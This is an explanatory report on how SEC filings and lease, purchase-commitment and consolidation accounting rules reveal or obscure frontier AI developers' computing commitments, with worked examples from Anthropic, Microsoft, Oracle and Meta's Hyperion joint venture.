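# Financial disclosure rules and the true scale of frontier AI computing commitments

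## What has to be measured, and which documents might show it

Companies that train the most advanced AI models need very large amounts of computing capacity, and they get much of it through long contracts with cloud providers, chip makers and data centre owners. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to sell shares to the public. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the computing commitments in that document at roughly $800 billion. Until then, outsiders had pieced such totals together from leaks, press releases and the filings of Anthropic's suppliers.

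Congress and the SEC designed prospectus rules for people deciding whether to buy shares. Other readers now use prospectuses to try to work out how much computing a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the limit of current capability) has available, and how much of it goes into building new models. Getting from a dollar total to either figure takes several steps.

### From a signed contract to a trained model

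Press coverage often treats five quantities as one, though they can differ widely: the money a developer has committed, the capacity its suppliers have delivered, the capacity it uses, the share of that use devoted to training, and the compute used in a single training run.

Suppose a developer signs a five-year, $90 billion contract for one million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses any mix of AI chips as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. The price is about $2 per chip per hour. A year later, the supplier has installed 200,000 of the million. Typically 150,000 are running, and the other 50,000 are in testing, under repair or waiting for work. The developer uses 100,000 of the running chips to answer customers' queries (inference) and 50,000 for training. Of the training chips, researchers use 20,000 for experiments and 30,000 for a 90-day run to train the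 next model. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, so if the run achieves 40% of that, it takes about 9 × 10^25 operations. At the contract price, the run costs about $130 million, or 0.15% of the contract's value.

If the same developer, with the same contract and deliveries, instead put all 200,000 chips on one model for six months, that run would take about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, more than thirteen times as many as in the first case. Nobody could tell from the contract which case had occurred.

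Real contracts complicate each of these steps, beginning with the money. SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns the AI developer xAI, disclosed in its prospectus that a customer pays it $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity until May 2029. The customer is Anthropic, according to the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. This is a conditional commitment, a promise that one side may end or that takes effect only if stated conditions are met. It can correctly be counted as $15 billion a year until 2029 or as only the notice period, about $3.75 billion.

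Computing capacity arrives after the contract is signed, sometimes years later. Cape Fear Advisors lists a twenty-year lease of roughly 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus, which the data-centre company TeraWulf disclosed in July and will hand over during 2027 and 2028. In December 2026, the lease therefore covers two decades of rent but no working chips. Across the industry, there is a similar lag between selling chips and putting them into operation. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that about 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI based the lag on the cloud company CoreWeave, which reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and of weeks by the end of that year.

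Delivered capacity may also be owned by one company and used by another. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, xAI's parent, covers all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the building is in SpaceX's accounts while Anthropic runs its models there. Google owned around five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, and says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind, Google's frontier laboratory, uses slightly less than half of Google's total. Counting only the machines OpenAI operates may understate its compute, because Microsoft also serves OpenAI's models to its own customers from its own machines. Including those would raise OpenAI's compute by perhaps 25%, with 50% as an upper bound. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not operate the machines,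 and Epoch AI leaves open whose compute this is.

The share of computing used for training is harder to find than any of these. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but that total covers research, training and inference together. Epoch AI derived it from the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre electrical capacity that OpenAI had chosen to publish, and electrical capacity does not show how the chips are used.

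### Why regulators want the training figures

Training compute is defined fairly precisely as the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an older chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations if it runs for a week at full speed. Multiplying by the number of chips gives the total for the run.

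Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available first filter for deciding which models deserve official attention. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models have more potential for harm. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but not a model's abilities or its number of users. An outsider, such as the cloud company that supplied the chips, can check the figure without learning how the developer built the model. Heim and Koessler concede that the link to risk is loose, because some large models are harmless, some small ones are harmful, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. They therefore want a threshold to trigger scrutiny, but not to settle by itself which safety measures a company must take.

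Lawmakers have set legal thresholds based on the number of operations used in training. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, but California later used the same 10^26 threshold in its frontier AI law, SB 53. In the invented case, the developer's smaller run falls just short of 10^26 operations and its larger run easily exceeds it, though the $90 billion is the same in both.

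A regulator has a separate reason to want to know what share of capacity goes to training. That share limits how large the next training run can be, and it can change months before there is a model to test.

The definition itself is open to dispute. Training now has at least two stages, starting with pre-training, a long run on huge amounts of data, followed by later rounds that refine the result. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, arguing that the later rounds usually added about 1% more compute and at most about 14%. A recital of the EU's AI Act counts both stages. Heim and Koessler's percentages date from 2024, and developers have since put far more compute into the later rounds, so whether to count them matters more now.

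### The documents

Most of what companies disclose about their compute contracts reaches the public through four SEC forms.

| Form | What it is | When a company files it | Where compute contracts may appear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10-K | Annual report, with accounts that an outside auditor has examined | Within 60 to 90 days of the end of its financial year, depending on its size | Notes on leases and commitments; management's discussion of future cash needs |
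| 10-Q | Shorter quarterly report, with unaudited accounts | Within 40 or 45 days of the end of each of the first three quarters | Updates to the same notes |
| S-1 | Registration of shares for sale to the public; the prospectus makes up most of it | Before the sale, with amendments until the SEC lets it take effect | The same notes, often public for the first time; descriptions of suppliers; some contracts as attachments |
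| 8-K | Report of a single important event | Usually within four business days | A large new contract, if it is material and outside the ordinary course of business |

The last condition in the table matters for AI companies because a developer that rents compute all the time may reasonably regard one more rental as ordinary business, which does not by itself require an 8-K.

A company amends its S-1 as the offering proceeds, so anyone who quotes a figure from one needs to give the date of the version. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, has blanks for the price and the number of shares, and a warning that the information "is not complete and may be changed". That first version also lacked full accounts for the third quarter, which had ended 26 days earlier. Some readers accused the company of hiding them. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely because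 he believed Anthropic was not equipped to prepare full accounts to S-1 standard in that time, and he expected the numbers in the next amendment. The cover also has the standard caution that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. SEC staff read a draft and ask questions about it, but the company remains responsible for its truth, and auditors examine only the financial statements.

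In any of these forms, where a number appears matters as much as the number itself. The balance sheet is a table of what a company owns and owes on one date. The footnotes that follow, often dozens of pages, explain the table and add obligations it omits. A promise to pay for something the supplier has not yet provided usually belongs in the footnotes. If the invented $90 billion contract were a lease, the developer would record a debt on its balance sheet for the 200,000 chips it had received and mention the other 800,000 in a note. If it were a contract for cloud services, the balance sheet might show almost nothing. Lease accounting rules, covered in the next section, determine which treatment applies.

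Materiality decides whether a company has to disclose a fact. Under decisions of the US Supreme Court, chiefly *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) and *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Because the test considers only investors, the size of a training run could matter a great deal to an AI safety agency and still not be material. Materiality also depends on the size of the company. A $5 billion contract could transform a small data-centre landlord and barely register in the accounts of Google's parent, Alphabet, so the landlord may have to describe a deal that its customer can leave out. Suppliers' filings can omit deals too. Cape Fear Advisors found a CoreWeave deal with Anthropic, reported at $6.8 billion, in a CoreWeave press release but in none of the company's SEC filings.

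American companies use US GAAP (generally accepted accounting principles), which the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes. Most other large economies require or allow International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which the International Accounting Standards Board in London writes. A foreign company with shares listed in New York may give the SEC accounts under IFRS. It generally files an annual Form 20-F instead of a 10-K and does not have to file a 10-Q. The American developers all report under GAAP or would have to if they listed their shares. Some companies that invest in them or make their chips use IFRS, including SoftBank, the Japanese group that is one of OpenAI's largest investors, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most advanced AI chips. The two systems treat leases differently and have different tests for consolidation, the inclusion of another entity's assets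 and debts in a company's own accounts. Companies on opposite sides of a deal can therefore publish figures that do not match, even when both report honestly.

### Which developers have to file

A company must file regular reports with the SEC if it lists its shares on a US exchange or has sold securities to the public under a registration statement. A private company must also file if it has more than $10 million in assets and at least 2,000 shareholders of record, or at least 500 who do not meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. Employees who received their shares as pay do not count, and a fund that pools many investors can normally count as one holder, so a private company can grow very large without reaching the limit. It may raise billions with no public document beyond a Form D, a short notice of how much it is selling that contains nothing about compute.

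Among the main frontier developers in December 2026, only OpenAI files no regular reports, directly or through a parent.

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are frontier laboratories within companies that have been listed for many years. These companies file everything in the table above except the S-1, but they report commitments for the whole group, combining cloud customers, advertising systems and frontier models. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented. Outside estimates for mid-2025 split Meta's compute about equally between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Meta has since shifted towards frontier work, but Epoch AI could not determine by how much. Google and Meta also buy most of their chips outright. A chip that Google has paid for is an asset and no longer a commitment, so a developer with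 few outstanding commitments can still train a very large model.

xAI came under the same rules through its parent. SpaceX listed in June 2026 and raised more than $85 billion, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. Its accounts cover rockets and satellites along with AI, and they have already been useful for a purpose SpaceX hardly intended, as a source on what Anthropic pays for compute.

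Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a draft S-1 confidentially, which SEC rules permit. Allie Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s confidential S-1 signals summer AI IPO race could heat up fast*, noted how odd it was for a company to publicise a document that no outsider could read. The SEC's staff had Anthropic's figures for 21 weeks before the public version appeared on 26 October, and in November the company raised $81 billion, as Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Anthropic now owes the same periodic reports as Meta. Its first 10-K, for 2026, should arrive by the end of March 2027 and will let readers compare its commitments at two dates for the first time.

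OpenAI has started the same process but not finished it. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) disclosed that the company had also submitted a draft. OpenAI said it was announcing the submission because it expected a leak, and added that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". According to The Decoder, its chief executive, Sam Altman, then refused to list at a valuation below $1 trillion. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reported that on 4 December OpenAI was still private and planned to list in 2027. When the public will see audited figures for OpenAI's commitments therefore depends partly on the valuation Altman will accept.

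For now, knowledge of OpenAI's compute comes from sources of uneven quality. The company voluntarily disclosed its capacity in gigawatts. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times the previous year's amount. Much of the rest comes from leaks, and Forlini notes that leaked figures from private AI companies often use measures that no accounting standard defines. OpenAI declined to tell her how it calculates its annualised revenue, the number that journalists quote most. However, OpenAI's suppliers, landlords and lenders do file financial disclosures, which outsiders can use to estimate what it has promised to pay.

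To measure a developer's compute from these documents, a reader has to establish whether the dollar figures are complete once the footnotes, separate legal vehicles and the other side of each contract are included. The reader also needs to know whether those dollars can be converted into the scale of training.

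## Reading a company's own lease and purchase commitments

An estimate of a company's commitments starts with its own accounts. Microsoft's are a useful example because the company rents data centres on a very large scale, both for its own models and for customers such as OpenAI, and its annual report lists each type of commitment separately. On 30 June 2026, Microsoft had lease liabilities of $88.5 billion, a further $329.1 billion of leases that had not started, and $194.1 billion of purchase commitments. These figures come from different parts of the report and follow different rules, so adding them does not give a meaningful total.

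### Lease liabilities on the balance sheet

Microsoft's balance sheet listed $16.5 billion in long-term operating lease liabilities, less than a fifth of what the company owed on leases. The rest was inside two catch-all lines, "other current liabilities" and "other long-term liabilities", and a reader has to turn to the lease note, about 25 pages later, to find it. Most of the rest, $66.6 billion, came from finance leases, which resemble buying an asset on credit, while operating leases are closer to ordinary renting.

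The rules come from ASC 842, the US lease standard, which listed companies have applied since 2019. Under the older rules, a tenant could keep an operating lease off its balance sheet for the entire term. Now a tenant records almost every lease longer than a year, but an accountant must first decide whether a contract is a lease.

A contract is a lease if it gives the customer control of an identified asset for a period of time. The contract may name the asset, such as a particular building or a numbered hall inside it, or the asset may be identified because the supplier has only one that could do the job. A share of a larger pool does not qualify unless it is nearly all of the pool. An asset also does not qualify if the supplier has a real right to swap it for another, meaning the supplier could do so at any time during the contract and would gain from it. Replacing a broken server does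 not count as a swap. A customer that cannot readily tell whether the supplier's right is real must assume it is not, which makes doubtful contracts more likely to count as leases.

A customer controls an asset if it is entitled to substantially all the economic benefit from using the asset and can decide how and for what purpose to use it. A developer that has exclusive use of a hall of chips and chooses what to run on them meets both conditions. A company that sends queries to a cloud provider's general fleet, without knowing which machines process them, has only bought a service. Many large AI contracts fall between these two cases.

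A tenant records a lease liability only when the landlord makes the asset available, which for a data centre usually means that the building is finished and has power and cooling. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026), a guide from the investor newsletter Second Order, explains that a lease signed in 2026 for a hall that opens in 2029 stays in a footnote until 2029.

At handover the tenant adds up the payments it expects to make and discounts them, because a dollar due in ten years costs less than a dollar due today. For a level annual rent *P*, paid at the end of each year for *n* years at an interest rate *r*, the liability is:

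*P* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) / *r*

With rent of $1 billion a year and a discount rate of 6%, a ten-year lease gives a liability of about $7.4 billion, and a four-year lease gives about $3.5 billion. The undiscounted rent totals $10 billion and $4 billion, respectively.

A tenant with weaker credit reports a smaller liability for the same lease, because tenants usually discount the payments at the rate they would pay to borrow against similar collateral. Microsoft's average rate was 4.5% on finance leases and 3.7% on operating leases. At 4.5%, the ten-year lease would produce a liability of $7.9 billion. A young AI company that had to pay 10% would record $6.1 billion.

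### Renewals, short leases and variable payments

The biggest judgement is often how many years of a lease to count. ASC 842 requires the tenant to count the fixed period plus any renewal it is "reasonably certain" to take up. The standard does not put a number on this, but David Gonzales and Alastair Drake, accounting analysts at the credit rating agency Moody's, read it as more than 70% likely. In *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), they argued that data centre tenants can now justifiably judge renewal to be less likely than that.

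US data centre leases used to run for 10 to 15 years. AI has led tenants to ask for shorter terms with options to renew, because the chips last about four to six years. A company that signs today may not take over the building for two or three years, and renewing the lease will also mean paying for another generation of equipment. Few companies could be reasonably certain so far ahead that they will renew.

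The effect on the accounts can be large. Suppose the $1 billion lease above has a fixed term of four years and an option for six more. A tenant that thinks renewal is 65% likely records $3.5 billion, although the probability-weighted average of renewing and not renewing is about $6.0 billion. If the tenant then raises its estimate to 75%, the liability more than doubles to $7.4 billion, even though the contract hasn't changed.

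Meta has taken leases for a Louisiana campus with initial four-year terms, starting in 2029, and options that could extend them to 20 years. Gonzales and Drake quote Meta's figure of about $12.3 billion for the initial commitment, or about $3.1 billion a year. Twenty years at that rent would cost more than $60 billion. Landlords have reason to advertise the value with renewals included. Hut 8, a data centre company, valued one lease at about $7.0 billion for its 15-year base term and at up to $17.7 billion with renewals, in a filing that Hudson Labs' *Oracle Has $260B of Data Center Leases Off Its Balance Sheet* reproduces.

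Two other exclusions matter for computing. A tenant may leave out leases of twelve months or less and expense the rent as it falls due. It must also leave out payments that vary with use, such as electricity charged by the kilowatt-hour or extra chip-hours above an agreed minimum. Rents tied to an inflation index are included, using the index's level on the starting date. If the amounts are material, a lease note normally reports what short leases and variable payments cost in the past year, but not what they will cost in future. Microsoft's table of lease costs has no line for either.

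The twelve-month exemption could cover some large contracts. If landlord and tenant can each end a lease without a significant penalty, the lease lasts, for accounting purposes, only as long as the notice period. For example, either side can end Anthropic's contract with SpaceX on ninety days' notice. A tenant with a contract on those terms might record no lease liability. That would depend on how much it would lose by leaving, including from the disruption of moving its work elsewhere.

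A tenant also has to classify each lease as a finance lease or an operating lease. Broadly, it is a finance lease if it lasts for most of the asset's remaining life or if the payments add up to nearly all of the asset's value. Accountants commonly take "most" as 75%. A 15-year lease on a building with a 15-year life is therefore a finance lease, but if the company decides that such buildings last 25 years, the same contract covers only 60% of the life and may become an operating lease. Microsoft includes finance leases in its capital spending but not operating leases. In July 2026 it lengthened the lives it assigns to data centres (PYMNTS, *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*, 2026). Longer lives can therefore lower reported capital spending even if the company rents and builds just as much.

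IFRS 16, the international standard, has almost the same test for what counts as a lease, the same "reasonably certain" rule and the same twelve-month exemption. It differs in a few places:

- Tenants have no operating category, so they treat every recorded lease roughly as US companies treat finance leases. A change in the assumed life of a building cannot move a lease from one category to another.
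- When an inflation index changes the rent, a tenant recalculates the liability. Under US rules it usually leaves the liability alone and records the extra rent as an expense.
- Tenants may exempt items of low value, which the standard's drafters put at about $5,000 when new. This covers laptops but not AI servers.
- The standard lists renewal options among the exposures outside the liability that a tenant should consider disclosing. A reader of IFRS accounts therefore has a somewhat better chance of learning what the optional years would cost.

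### Leases that have not started

Microsoft describes the $329.1 billion in two sentences below its table of future lease payments. The leases are "primarily for datacenters", will start between fiscal years 2027 and 2033, and last from one to 20 years. This is the standard form of the disclosure. ASC 842 calls for information about signed leases that create significant rights and obligations, but it doesn't prescribe a table, and companies put the figure in different places. According to Sean, Alphabet also puts it below the lease payments table, Meta puts it in a separate note on commitments, and Amazon puts it on one line of a table, split by year. Oracle uses the phrase "additional lease commitments", so a search for "not yet commenced" would miss it.

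Gonzales and Drake collected these figures for Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle. In the most recent filings at the end of 2025, the five companies had promised $969 billion in future lease payments, and $662 billion of this was for leases that had not begun. The yearly figures, in billions of dollars before discounting, are:

| Year | Operating leases | Finance leases | Leases not yet commenced |
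| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 140 | not labelled | 71 |
| 2023 | 157 | not labelled | 152 |
| 2024 | 172 | 62 | 231 |
| 2025 | 202 | 105 | 662 |

During 2025, payments due on leases that had already started rose by $73 billion, while those on leases that had not yet started rose by $431 billion. Balance sheets include only the first group, so they left out most of this growth.

The $662 billion was equal to 113% of the five companies' debt, as Moody's measures it. According to an endnote in the study, this ratio overstates the eventual effect because the lease figure is undiscounted. Microsoft's finance leases, for example, required $89.7 billion of payments but were recorded as a $66.6 billion liability, or 74% of the payments. If discounting reduced the $662 billion in the same proportion, that amount would add about 84% to the companies' debt instead of 113%.

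Gonzales did not think the companies were concealing the $662 billion, though press coverage presented it as a hidden risk. He told Fortune's Nick Lichtenberg that they had not avoided a liability through clever structuring, and that "they have not yet received the services to trigger this liability", though they would. *Moody’s flags $662 billion risk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives his reply in full, but wrongly describes the whole $969 billion as data centres yet to be built, when $307 billion of it was for leases already running.

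Gonzales is right about the accounting. A landlord who never finishes the building has no claim to the rent, and the companies had published every figure he added up. But his reply does not address the other half of his study, which concerns the renewal years. Those years are missing from both the balance sheet and the footnote, and they will still be missing after the leases begin unless the companies change their view of how likely they are to stay.

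Later filings have made the Moody's total out of date. Microsoft's leases not yet commenced grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $329.1 billion in June 2026, more than three and a half times as much. The figure was $196.6 billion in March 2026, as 钟 (2026) reported in *微软第四财季新增数据中心租约超1300亿美元，AI算力扩张加速*, so it rose by $132.5 billion in the last quarter. Leases with a recorded value of about $29 billion started during the year.

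Oracle's commitments rose from $248 billion in November 2025 to $260 billion in May 2026, nearly all for data centres and on terms of 15 to 19 years, according to the filings that Hudson Labs quotes. Alphabet's rose from $23.9 billion in June 2025 to $42.6 billion in September 2025 and $85.2 billion in June 2026. Sean found that Alphabet's rose another 53.2% in the quarter to September 2026, which implies about $130 billion, and that Meta's rose 27.5%. He calculates that the five companies' commitments totalled about $1.3 trillion by late November 2026, roughly twice the Moody's figure from nine months earlier.

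In its 2026 note, Microsoft describes some of the arrangements as "subject to certain contractual conditions being met", a phrase that was not in the 2025 note. Part of the $329.1 billion is therefore conditional, and Microsoft does not disclose how much or what the conditions are.

### Purchase commitments and the liquidity discussion

*Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) defines a purchase commitment as a contract to buy servers, power or buildings later, which stays off the buyer's balance sheet until the other side delivers. The US accounting rule requires companies to disclose only contracts that the buyer cannot cancel, that have more than a year left to run and that the parties negotiated as part of financing the supplier's facilities. Many companies publish more, but each chooses how much more. Sean compared the September 2026 filings of Alphabet, Meta and Amazon and found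 that they count purchase commitments differently.

A company's total commitments can far exceed its lease figures. Alphabet's disclosed commitments for equipment, energy and leases together passed $1 trillion in October 2026, nearly eight times the level of a year earlier, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026). Leases that had not started made up only about 13% of Alphabet's total, but almost half of the more than $800 billion that Meta reported. Meta would therefore rank well ahead of Alphabet by lease footnotes, even though Alphabet's total commitments are larger.

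A reader can check how the pieces fit together in the liquidity discussion. This is the part of the annual report where management explains how the company will pay its bills, and it comes before the accounts themselves. SEC rules require companies to describe their material cash needs there, over the next twelve months and beyond. Microsoft still includes a full table, although the SEC no longer demands one. In June 2026 Microsoft listed the following, in billions of dollars:

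| Obligation | Due in fiscal 2027 | Due later | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debt repayments and interest | 10.7 | 61.0 | 71.7 |
| Construction | 29.8 | 4.7 | 34.6 |
| Leases, including interest | 32.4 | 411.1 | 443.5 |
| Purchase commitments | 169.0 | 25.1 | 194.1 |
| Total | 241.9 | 501.9 | 743.8 |

The $443.5 billion for leases in this table combines $114.4 billion in payments on Microsoft's existing leases with $329.1 billion for leases that have not yet commenced. The footnote also reports the $329.1 billion, so adding the two figures would count that amount twice.

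Microsoft's existing leases require $13.2 billion in payments in fiscal 2027, but the table lists $32.4 billion of lease payments for that year. The remaining $19.2 billion must be for leases that had not started by 30 June 2026, so a good deal of new capacity was probably due within months. The lease note alone gives only a window of several years for when those leases start.

Purchase commitments fall due much sooner than leases. Microsoft must pay 87% of its purchase commitments within a year. They consist of open orders and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays for an agreed quantity whether or not it uses it, and most relate to data centres. Its lease total is more than twice as large, but much of that is rent for buildings in the 2030s. Purchase commitments are therefore more useful for estimating how much computing a company will have next year.

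### Similar contracts in different notes

Whether a contract counts as a lease depends on details of control, so two companies that rent the same chips at the same price can have very different accounts. For example, two developers might each agree to pay $1 billion a year for five years. One takes a whole hall of chips that nobody else may use. The other buys the same number of chip-hours from a provider that can move the developer's work between sites whenever it chooses.

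| | Dedicated hall (a lease) | Capacity from a shared fleet (a service) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After signing | $5 billion in the footnote on leases not yet commenced | $5 billion among purchase commitments, if the company discloses it |
| On delivery | Liability of $4.2 billion on the balance sheet, at 6% | No liability |
| During the contract | Liability falls as the developer pays | The purchase commitment falls by $1 billion a year |

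The second developer looks less indebted, although it has promised exactly as much money.

The payments companies PayPal and Block both rely on outside data centres, but PayPal includes data centres in its leases, while Block treats the cost of similar third-party facilities as a product development expense, according to Bloomberg Tax's *AI Data Center Craze Demands Lease Accounting Judgment Calls* (2026). Their contracts may differ in ways that justify the different treatment, but outsiders cannot check because neither company has to publish its reasoning.

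A single company can report cloud capacity under both lease commitments and purchase obligations. In its November 2025 filing, Oracle described its $248 billion of lease commitments as mostly for data centres "and cloud capacity arrangements". It separately reported $10 billion of purchase and other obligations, also mainly for cloud capacity.

The split between the lease and purchase commitment notes hints at how a developer uses its chips, but not reliably enough to support an estimate of training compute. A contract for thousands of chips wired together in one hall for a single training run is likely to be a lease, because those chips are hard to swap for others. Capacity for inference is more likely to be a service, because a provider can shift customers' queries between sites much more easily. But accountants do not sort contracts by purpose, and developers also rent dedicated halls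 for inference.

### Common errors in adding up the totals

Published totals for the large technology companies range from $662 billion to more than $3 trillion, mostly because they count different things. Two other estimates come from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which the trade publication Telecompaper cited in *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants*, and from the credit news service 9fin.

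| Source | Companies | What it counts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gonzales and Drake, end of 2025 | Five large cloud companies | Leases not yet commenced | $662 billion |
| Sean, November 2026 | The same five | Leases not yet commenced | About $1.3 trillion |
| Telecompaper, citing Nikkei, 2026 | Five US technology companies | Off-balance-sheet commitments, including leases, chips and servers | $1.65 trillion |
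| 9fin, 2026 | A group that includes Nvidia and SpaceX | Leases not yet commenced, plus purchase and supply commitments | $2.7 trillion |
| 金融界, October 2026 | The same five as Moody's | All disclosed spending commitments | Over $3 trillion |

9fin then calculated that off-balance-sheet commitments were 77% of the group's $3.5 trillion of total obligations. Its figure for Microsoft is the undiscounted $329.1 billion from the footnote, while lease liabilities already on a balance sheet are discounted. Adding the two overstates the off-balance-sheet share. For Microsoft's leases alone, the mixed total is $417.6 billion. The consistent total is $443.5 billion before discounting, or roughly $333 billion after it if the 74% ratio from its finance leases is applied to the off-balance-sheet leases.

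Not all of this money is for AI. Microsoft's lease note covers offices, research sites and equipment as well as data centres, and its data centres run email, storage and business software alongside AI models. Meta's figure for leases not yet commenced includes energy and network infrastructure. Alphabet's *Commitments and Contingencies* note for December 2025 begins with $7.7 billion of content licences, which are unrelated to computing capacity. No large cloud company separates its AI commitments from the rest in these notes, so any AI share an outsider quotes is an estimate.

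Cancellable contracts cause the opposite error, making reported commitments too low. A purchase that the buyer can cancel usually stays out of the commitments note, and a lease that both sides can end at short notice may never appear on the balance sheet. The supplier may also omit the contract from its own totals. Alphabet excludes cancellable contracts, and those with an original term of a year or less, from its revenue backlog, according to its *FAQs and General Information*. A developer could therefore rent a large amount of computing from Google Cloud month by month without adding to either company's reported commitments.

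## Tracing data centres and chips held by separate vehicles

Some of the computing a company relies on belongs to special-purpose vehicles, separate legal entities that own and finance particular assets. Outside investors put in part of the money and the vehicle borrows the rest. The vehicle builds a data centre or buys chips, rents the asset to the company, and uses the rent to repay the debt. Kohli, Solomakhina and colleagues (2026), in *Financing the Data Center Boom*, a memorandum from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, write that such structures are paying for much of the AI build-out. The arrangement lets large cloud companies fund construction without raising the debt ratios on which their credit ratings depend.

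The lease rules determine how the tenant reports its rent, and the consolidation rules determine whether its accounts also include the vehicle's assets and debts.

### Who has to consolidate a vehicle

A company normally consolidates another if it holds more than half of the votes. Votes are a poor guide to who controls a vehicle, because contracts can settle nearly every decision in advance. After the collapse of Enron, an energy trader that had kept debt in such vehicles, US standard setters created a separate category, the variable interest entity. Broadly, an entity qualifies if its owners have put in too little money for it to survive without further support, or if they lack the usual powers and risks of ownership. Anyone whose gains or losses move with the value of the entity's assets holds a variable interest in it. Shares, loans and guarantees can all be variable interests.

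At most one holder, the primary beneficiary, consolidates the entity. *Beyond the hype* (McKenna, 2026) quotes the test from the accounting guide of the audit firm EY. The holder must be able to make the decisions that matter most to how well the entity does financially, and its own possible losses or gains from the entity must be large enough to be significant to it. A bank that lends 95% of the cost but decides nothing therefore does not consolidate the entity, and neither does a manager who decides everything but whose only stake is an ordinary fee.

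Partners can also share power over a vehicle so that none of them controls it. Equinix, a data centre company, reports that it does not consolidate its joint ventures because important decisions generally need its partners' consent as well as its own, according to filings that Hudson Labs reproduces. When no partner consolidates a private vehicle, its debts can be missing from all public accounts, because the vehicle does not publish its own.

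The test has no numerical threshold, and a company has to repeat it every reporting period. Under US rules, a tenant usually has no variable interest in its landlord if it pays a market rent, has given no guarantee and holds no fixed-price option to buy. Such a tenant may not need to apply the test. It reports the lease and need not mention how the landlord is financed.

IFRS 10, the international standard, applies one test to every kind of entity. A company controls another if it has power over the activities that most affect the other's returns, is exposed to those returns, and can use its power to change them. The last condition excludes agents who manage an entity for somebody else. For most vehicles the answer should match the American one. One example in the IFRS 10 guidance that bears on data centres is an entity that only buys customers' unpaid bills and collects them. Routine collection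 hardly affects its returns, but the handling of defaults does, so whoever decides how to handle them has the power, even if nobody has defaulted yet.

A company that has a variable interest in a vehicle but leaves it out of its accounts must still describe it in the notes, if it is material. US rules call for:

- the vehicle's purpose, size and activities, and how it is financed;
- the assets and liabilities that the company has recorded because of its involvement;
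- the company's maximum exposure to loss, and how it worked this out;
- the main judgements behind the decision not to consolidate.

IFRS 12 has a similar list. Maximum exposure to loss is a worst-case figure that doesn't reflect how likely the loss is, and companies calculate it in different ways. Meta includes the rent it has promised. In its note on unconsolidated landlords, CoreWeave gives a figure of $82 million for rent paid in advance, although its leases commit it to years of further payments. Companies can also group vehicles together, as Meta does when it reports $5.79 billion of exposure to "other types" of unconsolidated entities without naming them.

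### Meta's Hyperion campus

The best-documented AI vehicle holds Hyperion, a data centre campus under construction in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Bisnow's *Meta Pushes Its Largest Data Center Project Off Its Books* gives the campus's initial capacity as 2 gigawatts. In October 2025 Meta (2025) announced that it had moved the project into a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, the Blue Owl funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid about $3 billion to Meta. Meta kept a 20% stake. The partners agreed to fund the development cost of roughly $27 billion in proportion to their stakes, or about $5.4 billion for Meta and $21.6 billion for the Blue Owl funds.

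Beignet Investor, the company that holds Blue Owl's 80% stake, sold $27.3 billion of bonds, according to Wallstreetcn's *"Implicit Guarantee" but "Not Consolidated"!* (2025), which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. That is $5.7 billion more than 80% of the cost. The bonds were issued at a yield of 6.58%, which comes to about $1.8 billion a year. Meta pays no rent until 2029, so part of the extra $5.7 billion probably covers interest until then.

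The $27 billion pays for buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not chips. That is $13.5 million per megawatt, within Kohli and colleagues' range of $8 million to $14 million for a data centre without servers. With servers, their range is $21 million to $31 million. Hyperion's chips will have to be funded through Meta's own capital spending or other contracts.

In its quarterly report for March 2026, Meta (2026) gave these figures for the venture, in billions of dollars:

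| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Recorded value of Meta's 20% stake | 2.37 |
| Lease commitments for the first four years | 12.31 |
| Threshold of the residual value guarantees | About 28 |
| Meta's future funding commitments (the remainder) | About 3.3 |
| Maximum exposure to loss | 45.99 |
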